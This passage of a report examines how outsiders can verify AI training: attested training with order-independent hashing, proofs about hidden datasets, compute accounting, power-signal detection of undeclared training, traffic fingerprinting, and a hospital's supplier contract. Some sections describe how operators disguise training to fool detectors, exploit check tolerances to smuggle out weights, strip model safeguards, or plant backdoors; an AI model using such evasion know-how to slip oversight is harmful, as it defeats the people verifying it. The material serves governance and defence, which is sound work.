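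The main difficulty was that a large dataset doesn't fit in protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk that the machine's operator controls. If the software hashed the dataset before training, the operator could replace a record after it was hashed and before the GPU used it. The software therefore has to hash each record as it reads it. But training normally reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash gives a different result for each order, so the verifier would have nothing to compare the result with.

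PAL\*M solves this with an incremental multiset hash, which depends on which records the software read and how often, but not on the order. The software turns each record into a number and multiplies the numbers together, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. Suppose three records become 12, 30 and 45, and the prime is 101:

12 × 30 × 45 = 16,200, which leaves remainder 40

45 × 12 × 30 = 16,200, which also leaves remainder 40

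If the operator replaces the second record with one that becomes 31, the product is 16,740 and the remainder is 75. The software needs to store only the current remainder, however large the dataset is. Other records that give 40 are easy to find in this example, but PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, which makes finding them infeasible.

The operator might instead swap two records, for example to change which data the model trains on first, and the product would stay the same. To prevent this, PAL\*M includes each record's position in the dataset when it turns the record into a number. If the software requests record 2 and receives record 7, the result changes.

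At the end, the processor signs a report containing the GPU's own attestation and measurements of the dataset, the model's design, the tokeniser, the training settings and the finished weights. The verifier sees hashes, not the data or the weights, but still needs someone it trusts to confirm which dataset a hash belongs to. A publisher would usually supply an ordinary hash, so PAL\*M can also read the dataset once and attest that that hash and its own describe the same data.

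### What PAL\*M costs and leaves out

Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on a collection of books. Measuring each record from disk made training take about 6% longer. When the dataset fitted in protected memory, the software had to hash it only once, and the extra time was negligible. When they fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights, the measurements took at most 2.3% of the total time.

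Their headline figure is a slowdown of less than 11% for common operations, although their results reach 11.4% for a chat session. The slowdown is much larger for preparing datasets. Calculating statistics for the full book collection took 74% longer, because the hash takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record regardless of the operation. A developer can reuse the result in later runs, so the delay matters less for a dataset it uses often.

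These figures leave out the slowdown from confidential mode, because the comparison runs also used that mode. For a large model, this slowdown could be bigger than the time added by the measurements. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested only one GPU at a time and leave training across several machines for future work.

They checked their protocol formally with a program called Tamarin, which confirmed that an operator who controls the host's software can't forge or replay a report. But the analysis assumes that the hardware works as Intel and Nvidia describe. It excludes side channels, such as timing differences that leak a key, and the physical attacks that can undermine any remote attestation.

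### Which route suits which verifier

| | Proof of every step | Proof of random samples | Attested training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier has to trust | The cryptography and the proving software | The same, plus the network device | Intel, Nvidia and whoever guards the machine |
| Extra cost | About 1,000 times the training, for an adapter | An estimated 2–10%, plus the proofs | About 6% in one test, plus the cost of confidential mode |
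| Largest test | One adapter step on a model with 13 billion weights | No complete test yet | Training with 124 million weights, fine-tuning with 8 billion |
| What it reveals | The training procedure | The number of layers and the approximate size | Hashes of the data, settings and model |

Attested training is the best choice today for a customer who already trusts a large cloud company, but the risk of physical attacks makes it a poor fit for a government checking a rival's data centre. Proofs of random samples would suit that purpose better if they worked, although the government would still need to install and protect its own network device.

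The two routes can also be combined. Xia and colleagues describe a system that commits to intermediate values during fine-tuning and later reruns random parts in protected hardware. They report that it made training 11–36% slower. For a model with 14 billion weights, it also had to store 179–304 gigabytes per 2,048 training samples.

Another option is to let the verifier's computers read the secrets but not send them anywhere. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes examining random samples on air-gapped machines, which are not connected to outside networks. It treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" in case they mature. Air-gapped checks avoid the enormous amount of computation that proofs require, but both sides would have to agree on the equipment and guard it.

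### What can be proved about a hidden dataset

A verifier may care more about one fact, such as whether a certain book was in the data, than about the whole training run. Some such facts take fairly little computation to prove, because the proof covers only the dataset. To apply such a proof to a finished model, the verifier still needs one of the methods above to link the model to the dataset.

The developer can prove that a text is somewhere in its Merkle tree without revealing where. Peigné and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1,500 small equations for a tree with 30 levels, roughly as many as 17 of the multiplications in a training step require. This assumes a hash function designed for such proofs. With SHA-256, even a tree with 20 levels would need about 150,000 equations, so a developer that expects to prove things later should choose its hash function with that in mind.

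**Exclusion.** A sorted Merkle tree can show that an exact text is absent, but not if the developer has added random values to protect personal data. A zero-knowledge proof can show absence and still protect personal data, because it keeps the neighbouring hashes secret. The developer could also prove that no document shares, say, 50 consecutive words with a particular book, but that proof would have to cover the entire dataset and would take much more computation.

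**Licence class.** Akgül and colleagues include each source's licence in the commitment. A developer could then prove that every training batch came from sources labelled as licensed or public domain, without naming the sources. The proof would not detect a false label.

**Quotas.** Each step's proof can include a running total and show that the total is still within a limit. Suppose a developer promises to use no more than 5,000 documents written by other models and has used 4,920. It can produce a valid proof for the next batch only if that batch contains 80 or fewer such documents. Akgül and colleagues found no violations of such quotas in their tests.

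Peigné and colleagues suggest a less compute-intensive way to estimate what share of a dataset a public classifier would flag, for instance as medical text. The auditor picks random documents, and the developer proves the classifier's result for each. If the classifier flags 2% of 10,000 documents, the auditor can be 99% confident that the share in the whole dataset is below about 3.5%. The estimate covers what the classifier would flag, which may differ from what a doctor would call medical.

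### Facts that no computation can settle

A developer can prove that a dataset contains a patient's consent form, but not that the patient freely agreed to share the record. That depends on people and events outside the dataset, so it can't be written as an equation. The same is true of whether a licence would stand up in court.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations that consult an outside source, such as a human judge, a laboratory experiment or the web. It shows that, in a standard idealised model of hash functions, no zero-knowledge method works for all such computations, even if the developer and the verifier can spend much longer on the proof than the original computation took.

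The result changes if the outside source signs its answers. Suppose a lawyer reviews a developer's licences and signs a statement for each one that permits training. The developer could then prove that every document is covered by a statement with the lawyer's valid signature, while keeping the documents and the publishers' names secret. A verifier who trusts the lawyer would have reason to believe the documents were licensed for training, though the lawyer could still be mistaken.

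The same limit applies to automatic tools that certify where a web page came from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a tool can confirm that data came from a particular website but not that the website was right. A pirate site could pass this check, so the verifier would also need a list of acceptable sources.

Proofs about a hidden dataset can also reveal more than the developer intended. A competitor allowed to ask whether any text is in the dataset could test thousands of books and work out which collections the developer had bought, even though each answer is harmless on its own. The developer could answer only rights holders asking about their own works, which would keep most of the dataset's contents hidden but require someone to check who owns each work.

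## How can an outsider tell whether there was training that was never declared?

Even a perfect record of one training run doesn't show whether there were others. Suppose the French firm closes the record of its Frankfurt run on 30 June. In July an engineer copies the finished weights and trains the copy for another week on a customer's files. Every hash in the record still matches, because the record covers only the work up to June. The firm could also have been training a second model on other servers the whole time. To rule out both possibilities, an outsider needs evidence about everything the machines did.

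Regulators depend on what developers tell them. Ansari compared the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain, and found that none included an independent technical way to check whether a developer had reported all its relevant runs.

Governments that made an agreement about AI would also have the problem of detecting undeclared training. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side had explained how this would work. A limit on training would need much more checking than an incident channel does. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song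 and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from both countries, examines how far the two could cooperate on that checking.

A customer may let a developer process its files but forbid training on them. A breach of this rule is the hardest kind of undeclared training to detect, because training on one customer's files can take very little computation.

### Adding up the computation

Compute accounting compares what the chips did with what the developer declared. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies report each customer's total twice a year, calculated as

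computation = peak speed × share of peak used × seconds in use × number of chips

Suppose the French firm uses 1,000 Nvidia A100s for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the measurements show that the firm's chips averaged 40% of that. The total is

312 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 = 3.24 × 10²³ operations

The firm has declared one model with 8 billion weights, trained on 6 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that accounts for 2.88 × 10²³ operations, which leaves

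3.24 × 10²³ − 2.88 × 10²³ = 0.36 × 10²³ operations

or 11% of the total. The firm would have to explain the remainder, perhaps with records of failed runs and tests. In real projects the gap can be far larger, as it was for Apertus 1.5, whose main stages used less than a quarter of the project's allocation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the aim as confirming enough of the declared work that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

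The same percentage error matters more as clusters grow. If the measured use in this example were wrong by 3%, the error would be about 10²² operations, enough to train a model with 1 billion weights on 1.6 trillion tokens. For 100,000 A100s running at the same rate for a year, a 3% error would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than the EU's threshold for a model that poses systemic risk.

Accounting for compute doesn't help a customer who forbids training on its text, because fine-tuning the firm's model on 10 million tokens of that text would take about an hour on a single A100. The customer would probably learn more from a reliable log of who opened its files.

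The measured use normally comes from software that the operator controls. An electricity meter would give an independent but very rough check. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy an A100 needs for one operation ranges from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format. The same electricity reading is therefore consistent with very different amounts of computation.

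In the worst case, a verifier with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. A schedule that the researchers designed to defeat the meter hid at least 0.41 times that full-speed amount. With much more information, including the ability to rerun the declared work, the upper bound fell to 0.059. If this figure held for a whole cluster, 100,000 A100s could still do up to about 5.8 × 10²⁵ hidden operations a year, nearly six times the EU threshold.

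### Recognising training from physical signals

Another approach is to look for signs of training itself. Training includes a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the prediction and isn't needed when a model answers a user. In a large run, thousands of chips train together and pause about once a second to exchange results. The backward pass and the synchronized pauses both affect how much power the chips draw.

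Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a GPU's power cable and measured the current 10 million times a second. Both teams taught their software to tell training from other work, using labelled examples of each.

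In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of probe but gave the software only examples of permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the once-a-second rhythm in a whole facility's power use.

| Signal | Hardware and workloads | Detection | False alarms | Tested by |
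|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings from the chip | 9 types of GPU, up to 8 at a time, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy overall, 43–87% on the hardest unfamiliar disguises | 3.1% | Rahman and Tajdari |
| Current in the power cable, in 5-second recordings | One H200, 17 language models, 25 non-AI workloads | 97% accuracy without disguise, 48–88% on the hardest disguise, at least 98% with an extra rule | The extra rule was set to add none | Gargiulo and Kulp |
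| Current in the power cable, recorded continuously | One H200, one model with 168 million weights, 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of 5-second windows, and all 188 hidden episodes | One in 8.8 hours of declared work | Kimpson |
| Power use of a facility | Simulated data | At least 96% of 5-minute windows without disguise, and 87% of day-long runs with the strongest disguise | 1% per window, 0.1% per day-long run | Kimpson and colleagues |

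Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the software could report false readings, so the method needs chips that protect and sign them, and monitoring software that the operator can't replace. The method is closer to being useful for a cloud company monitoring its customers, because the company controls the host software.

An outside probe avoids that problem, but Kimpson's software can show only that a GPU did something unlike its declared work, which might have been harmless. The software raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was serving a model for less than half an hour of that time and was idle for the rest. With so little data from a busy GPU, the true rate during serving could be as high as about six alarms an hour.

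The method also depends on a good recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the software raised an alarm almost continuously whenever the GPU was idle, so an inspector would have noticed the mistake. But if the recording included some training, the software could miss hidden training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, spread it over several sessions, and later test the software with training they know about.

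If each GPU in a 100,000-GPU cluster caused one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and look for many GPUs changing at once, as would happen in a large training run, but none of these experiments used more than eight GPUs.

A facility meter would be easier to install than thousands of probes. In the simulations, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. But other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the detector, and Kimpson and colleagues have not tested it on a real data centre.

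The four ways of disguising training that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed it by 28–69%. In tests on a model with 30 million weights, the disguises that worked best against the facility meter needed 93–267% more computation to reach the same quality. A detector could therefore discourage cheating even if it missed some of it. But these figures cover only disguises that the researchers thought of, and a government could spend years looking for better ones.

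### Matching traffic to declared work

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre, in a form the verifier can't read.

1. Devices on the data centre's outside connections hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier.
2. The operator stores the original data.
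3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
4. For each one, the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the declared work and checks that the result has the same hash.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, whatever the amount of traffic. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that answers users at full capacity, the operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the hard drives would cost about 22.5 million euros, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The real amount could be hundreds of times smaller, because they assumed very inefficient storage.

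This design is meant to stop an operator from taking the results of hidden work out of the building. It doesn't directly detect training inside, and an operator might find a hidden model useful even if only short answers could leave. The checks also have to tolerate rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator could use this tolerance to get a 1-terabyte model out of a 200,000-GPU cluster in under three days. Making the answers exactly repeatable would largely prevent this.

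Nobody has yet built the complete device, but its main components exist, and stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration.

### What is in use, and what inspectors could add

The tools in use today are much simpler. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing and fraud detection. These records could support rough accounting, but each company sees only its own customers. A customer could divide its work among several companies, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information.

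All these methods also assume that the verifier knows where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none left, perhaps with remote location checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels. It suggests that inspectors check samples of sales records, and that governments share electricity data because it is less sensitive than other intelligence.

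People may notice undeclared training that instruments miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes whistleblower programmes in its framework, along with network taps and electrical sensors. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, and neither needs new technology.

Another proposal is to make a forbidden run impractical. Inspectors could divide a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run models for users and train small ones, but the groups could not exchange data quickly enough to train a large model efficiently. This would probably take only small changes to existing equipment.

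### Intrusiveness and industrial espionage

Even an electrical probe could reveal an operator's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that recovered a model's design or weights from physical signals. A facility meter that takes two readings a second would probably reveal much less. Rahman and Tajdari's readings give no direct access to weights, training data or code, so a company should find them easier to accept.

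In the traffic-hashing design, an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. But a verifier could work out a short message by hashing every likely possibility. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could find any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month, so they recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each message or hashing many messages together.

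*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, applies the same principle to its air-gapped checks, which would release only an answer in a format that both sides had agreed on. To guard against spying by inspectors, the operator could require teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. The draft argues that the whole system should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

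Even a well-protected system will sometimes raise an alarm because of a faulty chip or a software error. A government that was cheating could blame every alarm on faults, but treating every fault as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. The draft recommends testing the system to learn what usually causes false alarms. The two governments would also agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm. The operator would disclose more at each stage until the governments could tell whether the cause was a fault or cheating.

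## What can an organisation demand from its suppliers today?

A hospital can refuse to sign a contract, or to pay, until the supplier agrees to provide evidence, though it can't clamp probes onto a data centre's power cables the way a government inspector might. It has to ask for the evidence before training starts, because many of the records are impossible to recreate afterwards.

Organisations seem to know little about their AI suppliers, though the evidence is thin. In a multiple-choice survey by Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, taken before a workshop in September 2025, 14 of 18 respondents (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility. Their employers included Microsoft, Lloyds Banking Group and the Oxford centre itself, and the sectors covered did not include healthcare. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere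 from about 55% to 91%. People at a security workshop may also know their suppliers better than most, or may simply be more aware of what they don't know.

The 17 workshop participants also discussed why it is hard to get assurance from suppliers. One reason was a lack of standards for what a supplier should be able to show.

### Official guidance

Customers can start with three sets of voluntary guidance. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends ten practices. These include keeping a signed, append-only record of changes to data and using hashes to check data in storage and in transit. Whoever changes a dataset should sign the new version.

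The agencies also advise customers to "strongly consider requiring a formal certification" that a supplier's datasets and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this certification weak, because a supplier that never looked for compromised data could honestly sign it. A customer should also ask which checks the supplier carried out.

In October 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries published broader advice on AI supply chains. It suggests a question for each risk, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" It also suggests contract terms that limit the supplier's use of customer data for training, grant audit rights and require continuity of service. It advises customers to ask for bills of materials for the AI and the software.

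The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) is the most useful of the three for a contract's technical annex. It describes a data manifest that covers training, fine-tuning and test data and lists each source's version, origin, hashes, token count and processing steps. The manifest should also record the mixture, for example 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from news and 5% from forums, because someone who could change those percentages could give a bad source more influence without altering any file.

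### A hospital's contract

Suppose a European hospital group hires a company to fine-tune an openly available model with 8 billion weights on a million discharge letters, averaging 500 tokens each. The company rents GPUs in a third party's data centre. The hospital group has lawyers and an IT department but no AI researchers.

The GDPR already gives the hospital some of what it needs. A company that processes patient records for the hospital must get written authorisation to use subcontractors, cooperate with audits, and delete or return the records when the service ends. The contract has to make these duties specific enough to check.

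| Clause | Evidence the supplier can produce now | What the hospital takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Named hardware and sites | Serial numbers, addresses, and signed reports from the processors and GPUs | That the machine is at the stated address, and that its chips match their design |
| Subcontractors | A list with each firm's owner, country and access to the letters | That the list is complete |
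| Notice of changes | Dated notices, and new attestation reports when the software changes | That the supplier reports changes attestation doesn't cover, such as new staff with access |
| Data manifest | Hashes, versions, token counts and processing scripts | The origin of any data the supplier adds |
| Right to audit | Access logs, interviews and a repeat of the training | What happened outside the logged systems |
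| Logs and checkpoints | Signed copies, delivered during the run | That the logs were accurate when written |
| Signing keys | Signatures that the hospital can check | That only authorised people could use the supplier's key |
| Deletion | A signed certificate naming the drives and the method | That nobody kept a readable copy |
| Remedies | Proof of insurance, and a payment the hospital holds back | That the supplier could afford a large claim |

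**Data.** The hospital has an advantage over most customers because it holds the original letters. It can remove patients' names, hash every letter and sign the list of hashes before sending anything. The supplier then signs each later version, and the hospital can rerun the processing scripts to check the result. The manifest should separately list any text the supplier adds, such as medical questions written by another model, because the hospital can't check that text against its own files.

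**Audit.** Repeating a whole training run would be far too expensive for a leading commercial model, but it is affordable here. One pass through the letters takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹ weights) × (5 × 10⁸ tokens) = 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed would need about 17 hours for the job. Even if the job actually took four times as long, repeating it would cost about $200 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, much less than the auditor's fee.

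The contract should require the supplier to fix the order of additions and record the random seed, the software versions and the number and type of GPUs. An auditor who repeats the run on the same set-up should then get the same weights. A match would be strong evidence that the delivered model came from the listed data and the named base model.

A match would not show whether the supplier had also trained its own model on the letters. The contract can forbid this, but the hospital would have to rely mainly on access logs to detect it. Confidential computing could help if the hospital released the decryption key only to an approved training program. A slowdown like the 13% that Asad and Grunseid measured would add less than $30 to the GPU bill here, though setting up the protection would take skilled staff.

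The supplier can't grant access to a building it doesn't own, so its contract with the data centre has to include the hospital's audit rights. Large cloud companies often offer an outside auditor's report instead of a visit. Such a report covers the company's general controls and gives little information about one customer's training run. A sovereignty rating has the same limitation.

The hospital could require 30 days' notice before the supplier changes the site, a subcontractor or the base model, and immediate notice of a security incident. It should also ask for notice of changes of ownership, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists as something to assess because control of a supplier can change over time.

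The hospital should sign the original dataset and keep the key that encrypts it, while the supplier signs its processing records and the finished model. Then neither can forge the other's records without stealing the other's signing key. Both can sign with free tools.

The supplier should also sign each checkpoint when saving it and check the signature before resuming training, as the Coalition for Secure AI advises. A full checkpoint would take about 140 gigabytes, an estimate scaled down from the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. Storing ten would cost about $28 a month, at an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte.

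**Deletion.** Keeping checkpoints as evidence conflicts with deleting patient data, because a model can memorise parts of the letters. The hospital can resolve this by taking its own copies of the logs and checkpoints and making the supplier delete everything else, including backups. NSA, CISA, FBI and partners list destroying the encryption key as one way to wipe a drive. If the hospital holds the only key, it can do this without the supplier's help, but this doesn't remove copies that someone made while the data were readable.

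**Remedies.** Compensation is hard to enforce if the hospital can't prove a breach. The contract should tie remedies to events that are easy to prove, such as a missing log, a hash that doesn't match or an unlisted subcontractor. The hospital might hold back 20% of the price until it has received the records and an auditor has repeated the run. If the repeated run doesn't match the original and the supplier can't explain why, the supplier should retrain the model at its own expense. Clauses that limit access to patient records matter more than the size of the penalty, because payment can't undo a leak.

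### The base model as a supplier

The developer of the openly available base model is also a supplier, but the hospital has no contract with it. Open licences usually disclaim any warranty. The fine-tuning company can accept responsibility for choosing the model, but it can't certify training data it has never seen.

The hospital's main power is therefore to choose a different model. The NSA, CISA, the FBI and their partners advise caution with any model whose developer gives no assurances about its data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends models that come with a list of data sources and known limitations, in file formats that can't run hidden code when loaded. Olmo 3 goes further than a list of sources because its training tokens are public. But a well-documented model may perform worse on medical text, so the hospital should compare candidates on its own letters before deciding.

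The contract should name the exact version of the base model, its hash and any earlier models it came from. The hospital should download its own copy in case the original disappears. The hospital will receive the finished weights, so it could later hire someone to compare them with the named base model, using the kind of ancestry test that Zhu and colleagues developed.

Suppliers don't always volunteer where their models come from. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

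### Should the hospital rule out Chinese models?

Composer 2 was one of the examples in a seven-month investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026). The committees' Republican chairs published the results in November 2026. Investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and received classified briefings.

Airbnb said that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, running on servers in the United States, helped with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It had earlier said that its AI work ran overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one, which was built into a larger system, could take six months,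 but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer for its models, so a hospital can't find Chinese models by searching its invoices. It has to ask its suppliers and its own engineers.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs made 12 recommendations. They want an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The Trump administration has considered a milder measure that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026).

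The chairs have some good arguments. Chinese developers answer to a government that could pressure them, and ordinary tests may miss behaviour that developers built in. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, so later versions of a free model may not be free. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions.

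That result is a reason to test a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that every Chinese model has the same weakness. Other evidence in the House report is less relevant to a hospital. Chinese military projects have specified some of the same model families that American companies use, but that doesn't show the models contain backdoors. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes a finding that someone could remove most of one Chinese model's safeguards for an estimated $4,400. Misuse is a serious concern, but people can also retrain American open-weight models to remove their safeguards.

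A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to where patient data will go. The committees accept that running a Chinese model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The same reasoning applies to a European hospital that runs the model on servers it controls and blocks outside connections.

A developer's nationality is also a poor guide to what went into its model. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including Claude and GPT, to train their own. Composer 2, an American product, is built on a Chinese base model. Anyone can plant text on the web that ends up in models from any country.

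A blanket ban is therefore hard to justify for a model that drafts letters on an isolated server for doctors to check. The hospital should demand the same documents and run the same tests whatever country a model comes from. It could still reasonably count a developer's exposure to government pressure against a model, since testing can't rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger. That risk matters more if the model can issue commands to other systems. An American hospital with federal contracts also has a practical reason to avoid Chinese models, because it might have to replace them at short notice if Congress adopts the chairs' proposal.

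### Which measures to take first

The hospital should start with the steps that take little time or money now but would be impossible or much harder to take later. A million letters come to about 2 gigabytes of text, which a laptop can hash in seconds. Naming the base model and recording its hash takes a few minutes. Collecting signed logs and checkpoints during the run costs little more than the storage. The clauses on subcontractors, changes, deletion and held-back payment mainly take lawyers' time, and the hospital can reuse them in other contracts.

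The next demand is a repeat of the training run. The supplier has to prepare for it from the start, but the hospital can decide later whether to pay an auditor. Confidential computing is worth considering if the hospital's main worry is that someone at the supplier or data centre might read or reuse the letters. Site visits are expensive, so the hospital could save them for cases where the records don't match or the supplier reports an incident.

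The organisation should also plan how to replace the model before building it into other systems. It should keep the cleaned letters, the processing scripts and a set of test questions, so that another company could fine-tune a different base model and compare the results. DoorDash's estimate of six months for one model suggests how long a replacement can take once other software depends on the original.
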